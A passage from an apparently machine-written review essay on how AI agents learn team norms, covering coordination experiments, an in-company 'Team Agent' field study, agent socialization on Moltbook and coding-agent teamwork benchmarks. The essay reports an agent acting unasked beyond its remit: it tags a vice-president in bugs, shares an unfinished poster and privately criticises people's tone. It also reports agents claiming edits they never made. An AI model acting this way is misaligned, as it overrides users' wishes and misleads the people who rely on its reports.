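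Watching an agent follow a group's unwritten rules is not enough to establish that it has understood them. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar point about populations of agents, which can behave alike whether or not they share expectations about how to behave. Anagnou and Salge prefer to start with behaviour, because a machine might sustain norms in ways unlike human psychology. But they also want researchers to intervene, for instance by stopping the agents from rewarding and punishing one another and seeing whether the pattern of behaviour disappears.

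### Who goes first at a crossing

Sanctions come too late in some situations. When a driver and a pedestrian approach the same crossing, they have a few seconds to settle who goes first, and they usually do it without a word. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (July 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues studied how people do this and whether a language model can learn to.

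They recruited 96 people to play a simple computer game in pairs, which produced 3,456 encounters between two humans. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle on paths that crossed. The players could speed up or slow down but not steer or communicate, and an encounter lasted about six seconds. Each player started with 50 points and lost some for every moment spent changing speed. The first to cross earned another 50. A collision left the vehicle's player with −100 points and the pedestrian's with −150. A pair's combined score could therefore range from −250 to 150.

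Yang and colleagues sorted the encounters by the two players' combined score and looked for what distinguished the good ones. In the best encounters, one player kept a steady speed while the other accelerated through. In weaker ones, both accelerated before one gave way, and in collisions neither player gave way. They summarised the differences in three principles.

The first is outcome predictability: in a good encounter, it soon becomes clear who will go first. To measure this, they trained a small neural network to estimate, from the last second of movement, the probability of each of three outcomes: the pedestrian crosses first, the vehicle crosses first, or they collide. They then calculated the entropy of these probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty:

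h = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

Suppose the vehicle has a 0.90 probability of going first and the other two outcomes have probabilities of 0.05 each. The likely outcome contributes 0.90 × 0.152, or about 0.14, and each unlikely one contributes 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.22, so the entropy is about 0.57 bits. If all three outcomes are equally likely, the entropy reaches its maximum of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Yang and colleagues added up the entropy over each encounter and found that a total of 5.27 roughly separated the best encounters from the rest. That total corresponds to about 0.85 bits throughout an encounter of average length.

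Value alignment, the second principle, means that the players take complementary attitudes, so that one claims priority and the other yields. Yang and colleagues expressed each player's attitude as an angle:

θ = arctan(r_other / r_self)

Here r_self increases with a player's own average speed so far and current speed, and r_other increases with the other player's average speed. An angle near 0° indicates that a player is pushing ahead, and one near 90° indicates that the player is giving way. If one player's r_self is three times r_other, that player's angle is about 18°. If the other player has the reverse ratio, their angle is about 72°, and the two angles add up to 90°. If both players push ahead at 18°, the sum is only about 36°. In good encounters the sum quickly settled near 90°, while in collisions it stayed below that.

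The remaining principle is advantage awareness: players usually let whoever starts closer or faster go first. When the starting positions and speeds were balanced, the vehicle tended to go first, presumably because the pedestrian had more to lose from a collision.

### Copying people and stating the principles

Yang and colleagues tested five small, fast language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. None was its developer's most capable model, and newer models now exist. The models were too slow to play live, so each replaced a human player for two seconds at 6,924 points in the recorded games, while the other player's movements continued as recorded.

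With only a description of the game, the models did poorly. Three made collisions more likely than the human players had, without going first more often. ByteDance's model went first more often but also raised the risk of collision, and GPT-5.4-Mini was safer but too hesitant. Asking the models to predict the other player's intentions before acting hardly helped. Telling them to put safety first reduced collisions but made them yield too often. When the prompt included the three principles, all five struck a better balance between safety and getting across.

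To test this with people, Yang and colleagues trained small neural networks to imitate the decisions that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had made under each prompt, a technique called distillation. These networks react fast enough for a live game. Another 24 people then played against the networks, so no language model played against a person directly.

The policy distilled from the prompt with the three principles did best. Together, the person and the policy scored nearly four times as high as with the plain description of the game, and 43 per cent higher than the average for two people in the original experiment. That average came from different players in earlier sessions, so the second comparison is not within one group of people.

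Most of the gain went to the human players. They averaged 68 points with this policy, compared with about 41 when players in the original experiment faced each other. The policy's own score was only 24 per cent above the human average. In human pairs, both players sometimes pressed ahead or both hesitated, and one collision cancels the points from several good crossings. The policy could outdo them because its instructions were drawn from comparing their successes with their failures, and covered what to do when both sides were pushing ahead or neither was. Much of the improvement over the human average may also come from avoiding collisions. The policy distilled from the safety-first prompt scored only about a tenth less than the best one, or roughly 28 per cent above the human pairs.

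Besides the principles, the prompt gave the model current readings of the entropy and both players' angles, along with the threshold of 5.27. It also specified whether the model had an advantage at the start and should accelerate. The other prompts contained none of this extra information. The distilled policy played without the readings, but it had learned from decisions the model made with them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model would do as well with only an explanation of the principles.

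Yang and colleagues also trained policies to imitate the human players directly. In 1,000 simulated games between each pair of policies, none of the imitation policies did as well as the one based on the principles. The policy trained only on the best human encounters did worse than those trained on a wider range. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had not learned how to recover when an encounter went wrong, because its training data contained no such encounters.

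Their conclusion that copying movements can't recover the logic of human coordination is too strong, because their best policy also learned by copying. It used the same kind of network and training method but copied a language model that was applying the principles, so the examples seem to have made the difference. Human players' movements include hesitations and mistakes, and nothing in them marks which reactions made a crossing succeed. Rewarding an agent for keeping to the principles also worked. An agent trained this way by trial and error scored highest of all in simulated games, while one rewarded only for its own results was worse for its partners.

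In this study, researchers inferred the principles and the model followed them. The researchers had thousands of recorded encounters and a score that showed which had gone well. An AI teammate that joins an office has neither, and the people there may disagree about which of their habits are rules. The principles are also more general than the norms of a particular group, so a newcomer could not use them to work out whether to call the surgeon "Prof."

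## Can a team bring in an AI agent as it would a new colleague?

Newcomers to human groups rarely have to work out the norms entirely by themselves. The other members socialize them by correcting them, explaining things, giving them easy work first and forgiving their early mistakes. For example, a trainee who calls the surgeon by the wrong name probably won't do it twice, because someone will frown or have a quiet word afterwards. Several companies now sell AI agents as "teammates", and a team might hope to socialize them in the same way.

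### How groups bring people in

The psychologists John Levine and Richard Moreland describe socialization as a process in which the group and the newcomer change each other. *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (Koshy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the five phases of their model. In the investigation phase, the group and the prospective member assess whether they suit each other. In the socialization phase, each tries to shape the other to fit its needs. In the maintenance phase, once the newcomer is a full member, the two sides keep negotiating a role that both can accept. If their needs drift apart, they enter resocialization. In the remembrance phase, after the person has left, both look back on their time together. According to *Group socialization*, the model mainly fits long-lasting groups whose members communicate directly and regularly, such as work teams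 and sports teams.

Koshy and colleagues tested the idea that groups and newcomers influence each other, using 112 Reddit communities. They modeled the words a person posted as a mixture of the community's vocabulary and the vocabulary of other communities where that person had posted the month before. This mixed model predicted new comments slightly better than a model in which everyone fully adopts the community's language, and much better than one in which nobody does. Groups therefore seem to influence newcomers more than newcomers influence groups. The evidence for newcomers' influence is indirect, because the model measures whether people keep some of their old vocabulary, not whether established members pick up words from newcomers.

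In *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, Van Maanen and Schein (1977) distinguished six choices an organisation makes when it brings in newcomers. It can train them in a group or singly, and away from the job or on it. It can set the order of the steps or leave it open, and set the timetable or leave that open too. It can provide experienced colleagues as role models or leave newcomers without any, and it can affirm who they already are or try to change them. Researchers call the first option in each pair "institutionalized" and the second "individualized".

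Structured onboarding has drawbacks. In *Socialization tactics*, Ashforth and Saks surveyed business graduates four and ten months into new jobs. Those whose employers used institutionalized tactics were clearer about their role, less stressed and more committed, but they made fewer changes to how the job was done. Graduates left more to themselves rated their own performance higher.

*Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (2007), by the management researcher Talya Bauer and colleagues, was the first large meta-analysis of newcomers and pooled 70 samples. It largely supported a model in which an employer's tactics and a newcomer's own questions help the newcomer adjust, and good adjustment then improves satisfaction, commitment, performance and the chance of staying. *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (2025), by Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, updated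 the analysis with 183 studies. The table gives some of the 2025 correlations between signs of adjustment and later results.

| Sign of adjustment | Job satisfaction | Performance | Intention to leave |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colleagues accept the newcomer | .42 | .35 | −.27 |
| The newcomer understands the role | .38 | .23 | −.25 |
| The newcomer feels able to do the job | .32 | .38 | −.14 |
| The newcomer feels a good fit | .46 | not significant | −.31 |

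Acceptance by colleagues predicted newcomers' performance almost as well as their confidence that they could do the work did. Support from established members correlated with all four signs of adjustment, at .22 to .38. Undermining by established members had stronger negative correlations, at −.39 to −.50, though in fewer studies. Role models and affirmation correlated more strongly with adjustment than group training away from the job, which had a correlation of only .10 with feeling able to do the work. These figures don't establish causes, since capable people may also win acceptance more easily. Only 40 per cent of the studies collected data from anyone besides the newcomers, so some correlations may partly reflect newcomers who rate everything about a new job highly.

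An AI agent can't be satisfied with its job or resign, but its performance matters and, like a newcomer's, depends on what colleagues are willing to tell it. The human process also relies on many assumptions. Newcomers remember being corrected and have a reputation to lose, so a colleague's irritation can be enough to change what they do. They start on tasks where mistakes do little harm. They learn much of what they need informally, such as over lunch. They also expect to have a future in the group, which gives the others a reason to teach them.

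### An agent in more than 20 teams

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that Google, the researchers' employer, had placed in existing teams. The agent, called Team Agent, had its own account, so teams could give it access to chats, code, documents and bug reports as they would a person. People could call on it by name, but it also acted unasked, filing bugs it had picked up from conversations, scheduling meetings, turning brainstorming sessions into documents and sending people private messages about their tone. Its developers had instructed it to be friendly and sociable.

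More than 20 teams used the agent over five months, exchanging over 41,000 conversational turns with it. Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams, most of them software engineers. They chose some people who liked the agent and some who didn't, so the interviews show the range of reactions but not how common each was. Eight of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less, which is early even for a new human colleague.

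The study covers one company, whose staff are more used than most to experimenting with AI. Team Agent was an experiment, given a wide range of behaviours to provoke reactions, so a finished product might cause less trouble. Its developers co-wrote the paper, but the three researchers who did the interviews had no part in building it, and the developers saw only the findings and anonymised quotations. The researchers did not measure outcomes such as time saved or bugs fixed, so the interviews can show how the agent went wrong, but not whether the teams were better or worse off with it.

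### What the agent misread

Team Agent made some of its mistakes with documents. It treated all the files in a team's folder as equally current, quoted old or speculative notes with great confidence, and mistook differences between successive versions of a document for contradictions. One morning, a team's developers found notifications about a batch of comments saying that various things needed updating, and they lost working time checking them. The agent also turned casual brainstorming into documents, many of which nobody opened.

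It also misjudged people's roles. In one team, it tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. The vice-president belonged to the organisation and had access to the bug tracker, but anyone on the team would have known that fixing bugs was not the vice-president's job.

Judging when information could be shared was harder still. One interviewee had left an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the interviewee said it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. The agent, which had access to the file, then posted the link. The remark sounded enthusiastic, but the interviewee meant that the poster was not ready to be seen.

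In group chats, Team Agent did better when it could judge a situation from the number and pattern of messages. People appreciated it when it suggested turning a long exchange into a meeting, or asked two people who were dominating a channel of 1,500 members to move to a side thread. It was less reliable when it had to understand what an exchange meant to the people in it. It took a sarcastic joke seriously and privately objected to the "language" and "mood". It also mistook a lively debate for a conflict and offered to arrange a meeting between the two participants, who hadn't wanted one and had to decline.

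Even the agent's emojis caused confusion, because people on these teams use an emoji to signal that they have seen a message or are dealing with it, much as a listener uses a backchannel. One interviewee said that when the agent responded to a request for help, colleagues assumed someone was handling it and stayed silent, although the agent was not helping. An unhelpful reply could thus be worse than no reply, because silence would have prompted a person to step in.

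When it made these mistakes, the agent could usually read the relevant file or message, but it didn't know how the team regarded it, such as whether it was a draft or an old plan. People could label all their drafts and old plans, but until now they have rarely needed to, because their colleagues could tell.

### Friendliness and feedback

The interviewees disagreed about the agent's manner. One said they had never imagined that it "was going to try to be my friend". Another wanted an impersonal tool without jokes or emojis, and thought companion-like software would be bad for society. But one team gave the agent a name and female pronouns, and one member trusted it more because it was sociable. Another interviewee thought its personality helped people feel connected.

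Its feedback on colleagues was just as divisive. When an engineering lead told the agent to "stop talking" in a team-wide channel, it messaged the lead privately to ask that such feedback be given in private. The lead was impressed and shared a screenshot, and one interviewee saw this as a sign that the agent encouraged good behaviour. But the message about the sarcastic joke left an interviewee "freaked" out. Some people thought that feedback on how a colleague behaves is a manager's job and never an agent's. One manager disagreed, and could imagine an agent pointing out a manager's bad behaviour when nobody else on the team dared to.

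That same manager wanted no praise from the agent and rejected the idea that it was a teammate. Liking a sociable agent and accepting its criticism are therefore separate preferences, and a single setting for how human the agent seems would not satisfy everyone. Following each person's wishes is also hard in a shared chat, because everyone sees the same message.

The feedback also affected how freely people spoke. One interviewee felt they had to be "super positive all the time" to avoid complaints from the agent, and another compared the agent to Big Brother. Qadri and colleagues note that it collected and stored data much as the company's email and chat systems did. People seem to have felt watched because the agent took part in the conversation and commented on them.

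### Earning the freedom to act

Several interviewees said a new colleague has to earn independence, and Team Agent had taken it from the start. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one of them said. Another said the team starts junior staff on easy tasks and gives them more power once they have done those well. In their view, an agent that goes straight to difficult work and does it only moderately well puts people off. One person learned early not to trust the agent and began to ignore it, while another felt obliged to watch everything it did.

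Some teams devised their own stages for introducing an agent. One treated the agent like a new hire and gave it low-stakes work in the team's chat, where people could correct its mistakes. Another kept its agent in what an interviewee called a "walled garden". Another interviewee thought a team should first see how an agent handles direct instructions before letting it act unasked. Qadri and colleagues recommend building such stages into the software, with tight limits at first and more freedom as the agent proves dependable.

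The comparison with a junior employee works less well for judging when an agent is ready. People's abilities tend to go together, so someone who handles small jobs carefully will probably be sensible with larger ones. One interviewee said the agent was excellent at some things and terrible at others, a combination that is rare in one person. It might be great at debugging and still "get all the social norms wrong". A team could then learn little from its good record on bugs about whether it could decide who should see an unfinished poster. Teams would do better to grant freedom for one kind of action at a time, based on how the agent has handled that kind.

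An agent's record of carrying out instructions also gives limited evidence of how well it would act unasked, because the person giving an instruction has already decided that the moment is right. A team could gather more evidence by having the agent propose actions without taking them and counting how often people approve. Someone would have to review the proposals, and the team would lose some of the benefit of the agent's initiative until it was allowed to act. One interviewee said that the agent had found a fault by a route no human would have tried, and Qadri and colleagues attribute both its greatest successes and its worst mistakes to its freedom to act. They did not compare teams that introduced the agent in stages with teams that gave it full freedom at once, so the case for stages rests on the interviews and the analogy with people.

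How the agent arrived also mattered. People who felt their team had chosen to experiment with it put up with its faults, and one compared it to a puppy. Another felt it had been "thrust upon us" and resented every interruption. In Levine and Moreland's terms, that person had missed the investigation phase, when a group decides whether it wants the newcomer. Formal consent did not always prevent this feeling of imposition. Everyone had signed an agreement before the agent joined, and the agent could send private messages only to people on an approved list. Yet one interviewee could not remember anyone on the team agreeing to receive them.

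### Which parts of socialization carry over

Team Agent had a lasting memory, which is the most obvious thing a newcomer needs. Each team had its own copy of the agent, with a separate memory, and could write instructions for how it should behave, so teams with different habits could have agents that behaved differently. A team could use the memory and instructions to preserve any norm that someone had noticed and put into words.

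Corrections were less dependable. One interviewee would tell the agent to respond less often and it would agree, but they had no idea where, if anywhere, it had stored the change. A human colleague who says "sure" may not change either, but people have long experience of judging whether someone has taken a point. To protect privacy, the developers had also kept private conversations out of the agent's context in group chats. So when the agent asked the engineering lead to give feedback in private, any feedback given there would not have carried over to the group.

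One interviewee pointed out that a good programme manager uses what people say in confidence to act more wisely in meetings, without repeating it. The agent could not do this. Sharing one memory across all of a team's channels would have given it the context, but people worried that the agent would then repeat in a channel of 1,500 people what it had learned in one of 20. They wanted it to be discreet, though some admitted that engineers also struggle to judge what to share.

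Reputation doesn't work the same way for an agent. A person who mistakenly tagged a vice-president in bug reports would probably be embarrassed and stop well before the sixteenth. In the simulated café described earlier, the model lost points when it was sanctioned, but Team Agent lost nothing when it annoyed a colleague unless someone changed its settings or access. Its approval meant little for the same reason. "It can't reject you," one interviewee said, and called the relationship "entirely a veneer". Qadri and colleagues suggest replacing reputation with reliability, predictability and a clear record of which person is responsible for the agent. The teams' software was poorly suited to this, because people could not easily isolate or undo a chain of edits that the agent had set off in a shared document.

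People had informal contact with the agent only in writing. As one interviewee remarked, you can't go out to dinner with it. Human newcomers usually hear more of the team's private talk as people come to trust them, but some people began to exclude the agent. They moved discussions about hiring to channels it could not see, or set up private chats to get away from it. An agent that people avoid misses the conversations from which it could learn how the team works.

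People are more patient with a newcomer who has a future in the group. One interviewee said that colleagues will take time to explain things to a junior member who needs help, but expect an agent to "bring value" straight away. This is reasonable if explaining things to the agent has no lasting effect. But human newcomers tend to adjust better when established members support them, so a team that gives an agent no such help should not expect it to fit in by itself. The easy tasks that would suit a new agent are often the ones junior staff learn from, and one manager wanted to keep some responsibilities for people so that they could improve and advance.

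In most of these accounts, the people did the adjusting. They changed where they talked, what they said and how closely they checked shared documents. The developers also kept improving the agent during the trial, but a newcomer and a team would work things out between themselves.

### Do agents socialize one another?

If agents could teach one another a group's ways, a team could leave some of this work to the agents it already had. Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post, comment and vote, offers a test of whether they do. It launched in January 2026, and Li, Li and Zhou (2026) analysed its activity up to 8 February in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* By then, nearly 39,000 agents had written about 290,000 posts, which drew 1.8 million comments.

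To find out whether agents learned from votes, Li, Li and Zhou divided each agent's posts into batches of ten. They compared the three best-rated and three worst-rated posts in a batch with the batch that followed, using a language model that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then calculated the agent's net progress:

net progress = change in distance from the worst-rated posts − change in distance from the best-rated posts

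Suppose the distance between an agent's posts and its popular posts falls from 0.30 to 0.25, while the distance from its unpopular posts rises from 0.30 to 0.32. The agent's net progress is 0.02 − (−0.05), or 0.07, so it has moved towards what other agents liked. Average net progress on Moltbook was about zero. The results looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random, which suggests that the votes had hardly any effect on what agents wrote next.

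Comments had no more effect than votes. Li, Li and Zhou compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on. They also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations of real accounts or posts.

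The tests could have missed some kinds of socialization. Koshy and colleagues cite research in which people adapt their language within their first few comments in an online community, a change that would be hard to detect in batches of 10 or 20 posts. Li, Li and Zhou also measured whether agents moved towards the average of all posts on Moltbook, but a newcomer to a cooking forum should become more like the other cooks than like the site as a whole. And an agent can respond to votes only if its software shows them to it, which researchers can't determine from the posts.

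The data cover less than two weeks, and both the agents and the site may have changed since then. Agents on Moltbook did sometimes converge quickly on the same behavior. They took up a scheme for creating digital tokens in thousands of posts, which Li, Li and Zhou attribute to its direct incentive. Ordinary approval and conversation had no visible effect like this, so a team that adds a second agent would be wise to give it the first one's instructions and corrections directly.

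## What does a programmer lose when the partner is a coding agent?

Most of the people Qadri and colleagues interviewed were software engineers, but Team Agent mainly dealt with their chats, documents and bug reports. A coding agent works on the software itself. It is a language model with tools to read and change a project's files and run tests.

Human programmers commonly work together in two ways. In pair programming, two developers write code together. In code review, a developer submits a change, known as a pull request, and colleagues comment on it before someone merges it into the shared code. Both practices catch mistakes and pass on knowledge that nobody has written down. Suppose a newcomer is about to delete a check that seems to do nothing. A pair-programming partner might say that one customer's old files need it, that the team turns down clean-ups mixed in with other changes,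 and that the colleague who wrote the file importer would know more. The newcomer learns all this without having to think of a question first.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tacit expectations about style and architecture shape what developers tell one another, and that researchers studying coding agents have neglected this. They describe a "clarification spiral", in which a model starts coding without working out the user's unstated constraints. The user rejects the result and adds a request, which the model misunderstands in a new way.

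*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (2025) compared human pairs with programmers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and found knowledge transfer in both settings. Copilot may explain a programming library as well as a colleague would, but it can't pass on the reason for a decision that the team made in a meeting and never recorded. Human partners also both remember what they discussed, so two people on the team know it.

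### Faster code, weaker understanding

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested how well people understand code that an agent has written for them. They had 54 computer science students build a web game like noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, and randomly assigned each student one of two tools. Half got an agent that edited their code directly, and could accept or reject its edits. The other half got a chatbot that had no access to their code and gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the examples. Both tools used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

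The students had 50 minutes and didn't know a test would follow. They then answered 12 questions about their own code while seeing only short extracts of it. Some questions tested recall, such as which functions the code contained, and others tested reasoning, such as what would happen if a particular line changed. Finally, they had 20 minutes to add three features, including a reset button and another way to win. Everyone had only the chatbot for this task.

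Students with the agent built the first version faster and more accurately than those with the chatbot, but understood it much less well. Their comprehension scores were more than 0.8 standard deviations lower (Cohen's d > 0.80, p < 0.002). If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.8 would put about 79 per cent of chatbot users above the average agent user.

The agent users did slightly better at adding the new features, but they started from better websites. Once Balepur and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the first version, the agent users did worse. The agent seems to have given them a better first version but left them less able to add to it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

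The agent also hid differences in skill. Among chatbot users, students who had done better on an earlier web programming quiz built better first versions. Nearly all the agent users' first versions scored highly, although the students who knew more still understood their code better. This could make it harder for a team to know who knows what, because colleagues often judge someone's expertise by the work they see. A developer who submitted a good payment module with an agent's help may not be the right person to ask about payments.

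Students who reviewed and accepted the agent's edits one file at a time scored 78 per cent on the comprehension questions, compared with 62 per cent for those who accepted edits without reviewing them. The reviewers had also done better in the earlier quiz, and the two groups had only seven and six members, so the reviewing may not explain the difference. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored slightly lower than those who copied the task description into their prompts, perhaps because they were already confused, although Balepur and colleagues say that the students who copied the description had the lowest comprehension.

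The students seemed willing to accept the loss. When asked what they wanted for new tasks, even those who had used the chatbot rated an agent 3.9 out of 5 on average and the chatbot 2.7. "I didn't have to think at all," said one agent user.

The students in the experiment learned less about their code from reviewing an agent's edits than from writing it themselves. Professionals may review more carefully, particularly if they have to maintain the result. The experiment had no human pairs, so it can't show that an agent is worse for understanding than a human partner who does all the typing. But a human partner who wrote most of the code could still explain it the next day, whereas a new agent session starts without memory of the last one unless someone has kept notes.

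### What experienced maintainers know

In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. According to the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), the developers were 19 per cent slower with AI but thought it had made them faster.

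One of several reasons METR suggested was that the developers knew a lot about their projects that nobody had written down, so the AI couldn't use it. The trial did not test this separately. People who know a project that well also work fast without help, which could produce the same result even if everything were written down. When METR (2025) had agents work alone on tasks from these projects, it raised a related concern that some task descriptions might have been too brief for an agent to know what to do.

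A second trial began in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) considers its results unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI. Those developers may be the ones AI helps most, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. METR concludes, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the data are "only very weak evidence" of how much more. *METR's developer productivity research* rejects online claims that the second trial proves an 18 per cent gain, for the same reason. The slowdown of 2025 is therefore weak evidence about current agents, and neither trial measured how much of the remaining difficulty comes from unwritten knowledge.

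### Why maintainers refuse agents' changes

Refused pull requests offer more direct evidence, because a project's maintainers sometimes say why they refused them. None of the studies has a category for unwritten conventions, but together they give some idea of how often such conventions could be the reason for a refusal.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 600 refused pull requests by hand. Reviewers had abandoned 38 per cent of them. Another 31 per cent failed because of problems with the pull request as a whole, such as containing only set-up files, and 22 per cent failed because of the code. In only 4 per cent of cases, maintainers said they didn't want the feature, because it didn't fit the project's goals or changed too much.

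*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests and found visible technical failures in 36 per cent. Another 31 per cent were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating another change or being replaced by a newer one. The remaining third had no identifiable reason. Technical failures accounted for 48 per cent of rejections for OpenAI's Codex, compared with 24 per cent for Cognition's agent, Devin.

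*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research that points to a larger role for project knowledge. Maintainers accepted pull requests written with Anthropic's Claude Code less often than ones the same people had written themselves for the same projects. When maintainers gave a reason for rejecting a Claude Code pull request, it usually concerned the project's context. The main reasons for revising a change included following the project's own standards, fixing bugs and fixing documentation.

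A project's context includes more than its conventions, so the share of refusals caused by an unwritten rule could range from a few per cent to a sizeable minority. The 4 per cent figure is probably too low, because a maintainer who dislikes how a change is written may ignore it without comment. Duplicates can also result from missing tacit knowledge. A developer who talks to the rest of the team will often have heard that someone else is already fixing a bug, but an agent that reads only the code and the task description won't have that information.

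Other refusals have nothing to do with what the agent understood. The 14 reasons for refusing bug fixes in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) include failures of the agent's service, such as hitting a request limit. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found seven reasons that applied to agents' pull requests but not to people's. Its categories include changes submitted only to try out an agent, with no intention of merging them.

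Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, studied 9,427 completed pull requests by agents in fairly popular projects, up to August 2025. Maintainers accepted 72 per cent, about three-quarters of them without changes. When developers commented, they mostly discussed how easy the code would be to understand and change later. The most experienced contributors tended to suggest a different solution, while others more often wanted the code organised differently.

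However, acceptance doesn't prove that a change suited the project. Less experienced contributors were more likely to merge agents' changes without running any automated checks. Tests usually can't detect that an agent's new function duplicates existing functionality, and a developer may discover the duplicate only months later, after changing one copy and not the other.

### Two agents, one codebase

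Some of the most detailed evidence on how agents coordinate while coding comes from tests without people. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same code. The two features were compatible, but adding them usually meant changing overlapping parts of the code. In one task, one agent had to make images editable and the other had to add backups, both in the code that saves images.

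The agents worked on separate copies, so neither could see the other's changes, but they could send each other messages at any time. Khatua and colleagues then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. A pair passed only if all the tests passed. For comparison, a single agent did both parts of each task.

On average, pairs of agents succeeded about 30 per cent less often than single agents. With the best models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs passed 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half as many as one agent. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 69 per cent with two agents to 30 per cent with four.

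Sending messages took up to a fifth of the agents' steps and made no significant difference to success, but it did reduce clashes between their edits. Agents that stated a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the others. Pairs without conflicts sent about two planning messages for every question, while pairs with conflicts sent 1.3. This resembles the higher anticipation ratios of the fast human teams in Butchibabu's experiment. As in that experiment, the causation could be reversed, since agents already in trouble may ask more questions.

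Khatua and colleagues think messages helped the agents agree on where each would edit but not on what the code should do. One pair carefully divided the lines of a file but never discussed the values their two features needed to share. The edits merged without a conflict, but the program still failed.

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read through 50 unsuccessful attempts and identified three main causes.

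The most common failure, at 42 per cent, was a wrong expectation of the partner. One agent had said clearly what it was doing, and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which an agent warned its partner that adding a section they both needed would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's part.

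Broken commitments accounted for 32 per cent. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported doing so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not see the other agent's copy and had relied on the promise.

The remaining 26 per cent were communication failures. For example, one agent asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and got no answer, so both continued on assumptions that might not match.

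In the version of their study presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks, while agents solved three out of ten under the same constraints. The tasks were therefore manageable for two partners who could only send messages. Splitting a task takes extra effort for people too, but this result suggests that the effort alone doesn't explain why pairs of agents do worse than single agents. Even when each agent could build its own feature alone, the best models failed as a pair about half the time.

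CooperBench tests coding agents working with each other, not with a person. Khatua and colleagues expect both kinds of teamwork to depend on the same abilities. But a human partner might notice when an agent hasn't done what it said it would and fix the resulting problems, or might make matters worse by leaving more unsaid.

### Newer scores

Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in January. CooperBench (2026) reports May results for GPT-5.5 agents working as equals and in a team where one agent led and merged the work. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 with and without a system that turns lessons from past collaboration into rules that the software enforces. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed.

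| Models and test | One agent | Two equal agents | Two agents with a leader or enforced rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, messages only | about 50 | 25 | not tested |
| GPT-5.5, 50 tasks, messages only | 48 | 26 | not tested |
| GPT-5.5, full benchmark, shared code | 56 | 51 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks | 55 | 28 | 60 |

Two GPT-5.5 agents that could only exchange messages still did about half as well as one. The gap almost disappeared when each could fetch the other's code. CooperBench found that pairs with shared code beat single agents 28 to 24 in one run of 50 tasks and lost 25 to 27 in another, so the remaining difference is small and uncertain. Seeing a partner's work apparently helped more than talking about it, much as shared notes helped the silent teams in the clinic that Paliskara and colleagues simulated.

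But sharing code also led the two agents to submit identical code in 32 per cent of cases. CooperBench attributes this to each agent copying from the other until one of the features was lost.

Du and colleagues excluded 183 broken tasks from the 652 in their full test. Broken tasks probably lower the scores of pairs and single agents alike, so the comparison between the two is more reliable than either score. On the remaining 469, pairs using their system passed 79 per cent.

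*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) separates having information about a partner from acting on it. When agents received a plan describing how a partner's work would affect theirs, the strongest models always adapted correctly, and a small model did so 60 per cent of the time. Stronger models still needed the plan, because an agent can't adapt to a change it can't see.

Results from games are more favourable. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), the strongest coding agents achieved the best scores so far with unfamiliar partners in a newer version of Overcooked and in Yokai, a cooperative card game. Specialised methods still did better on most measures in Hanabi, another cooperative card game. Weaker models did worse in all three games. A game has fixed rules and a scoring system that all the players know, so an agent can work out in advance a good deal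 about how a sensible partner will play, but it can't work out in this way why a software team has kept an odd piece of code.

### Does delegation need less tacit coordination?

If two agents do worse together than one does alone, a person may also do better to hand an agent a whole task than to share it line by line. Two people who pair have to follow each other's thinking as they work, while someone who delegates has to explain the task at the start and judge the result at the end, with little to do in between. Much of what a partner would have explained may already be in the code, tests and change history, which an agent can read faster than a person.

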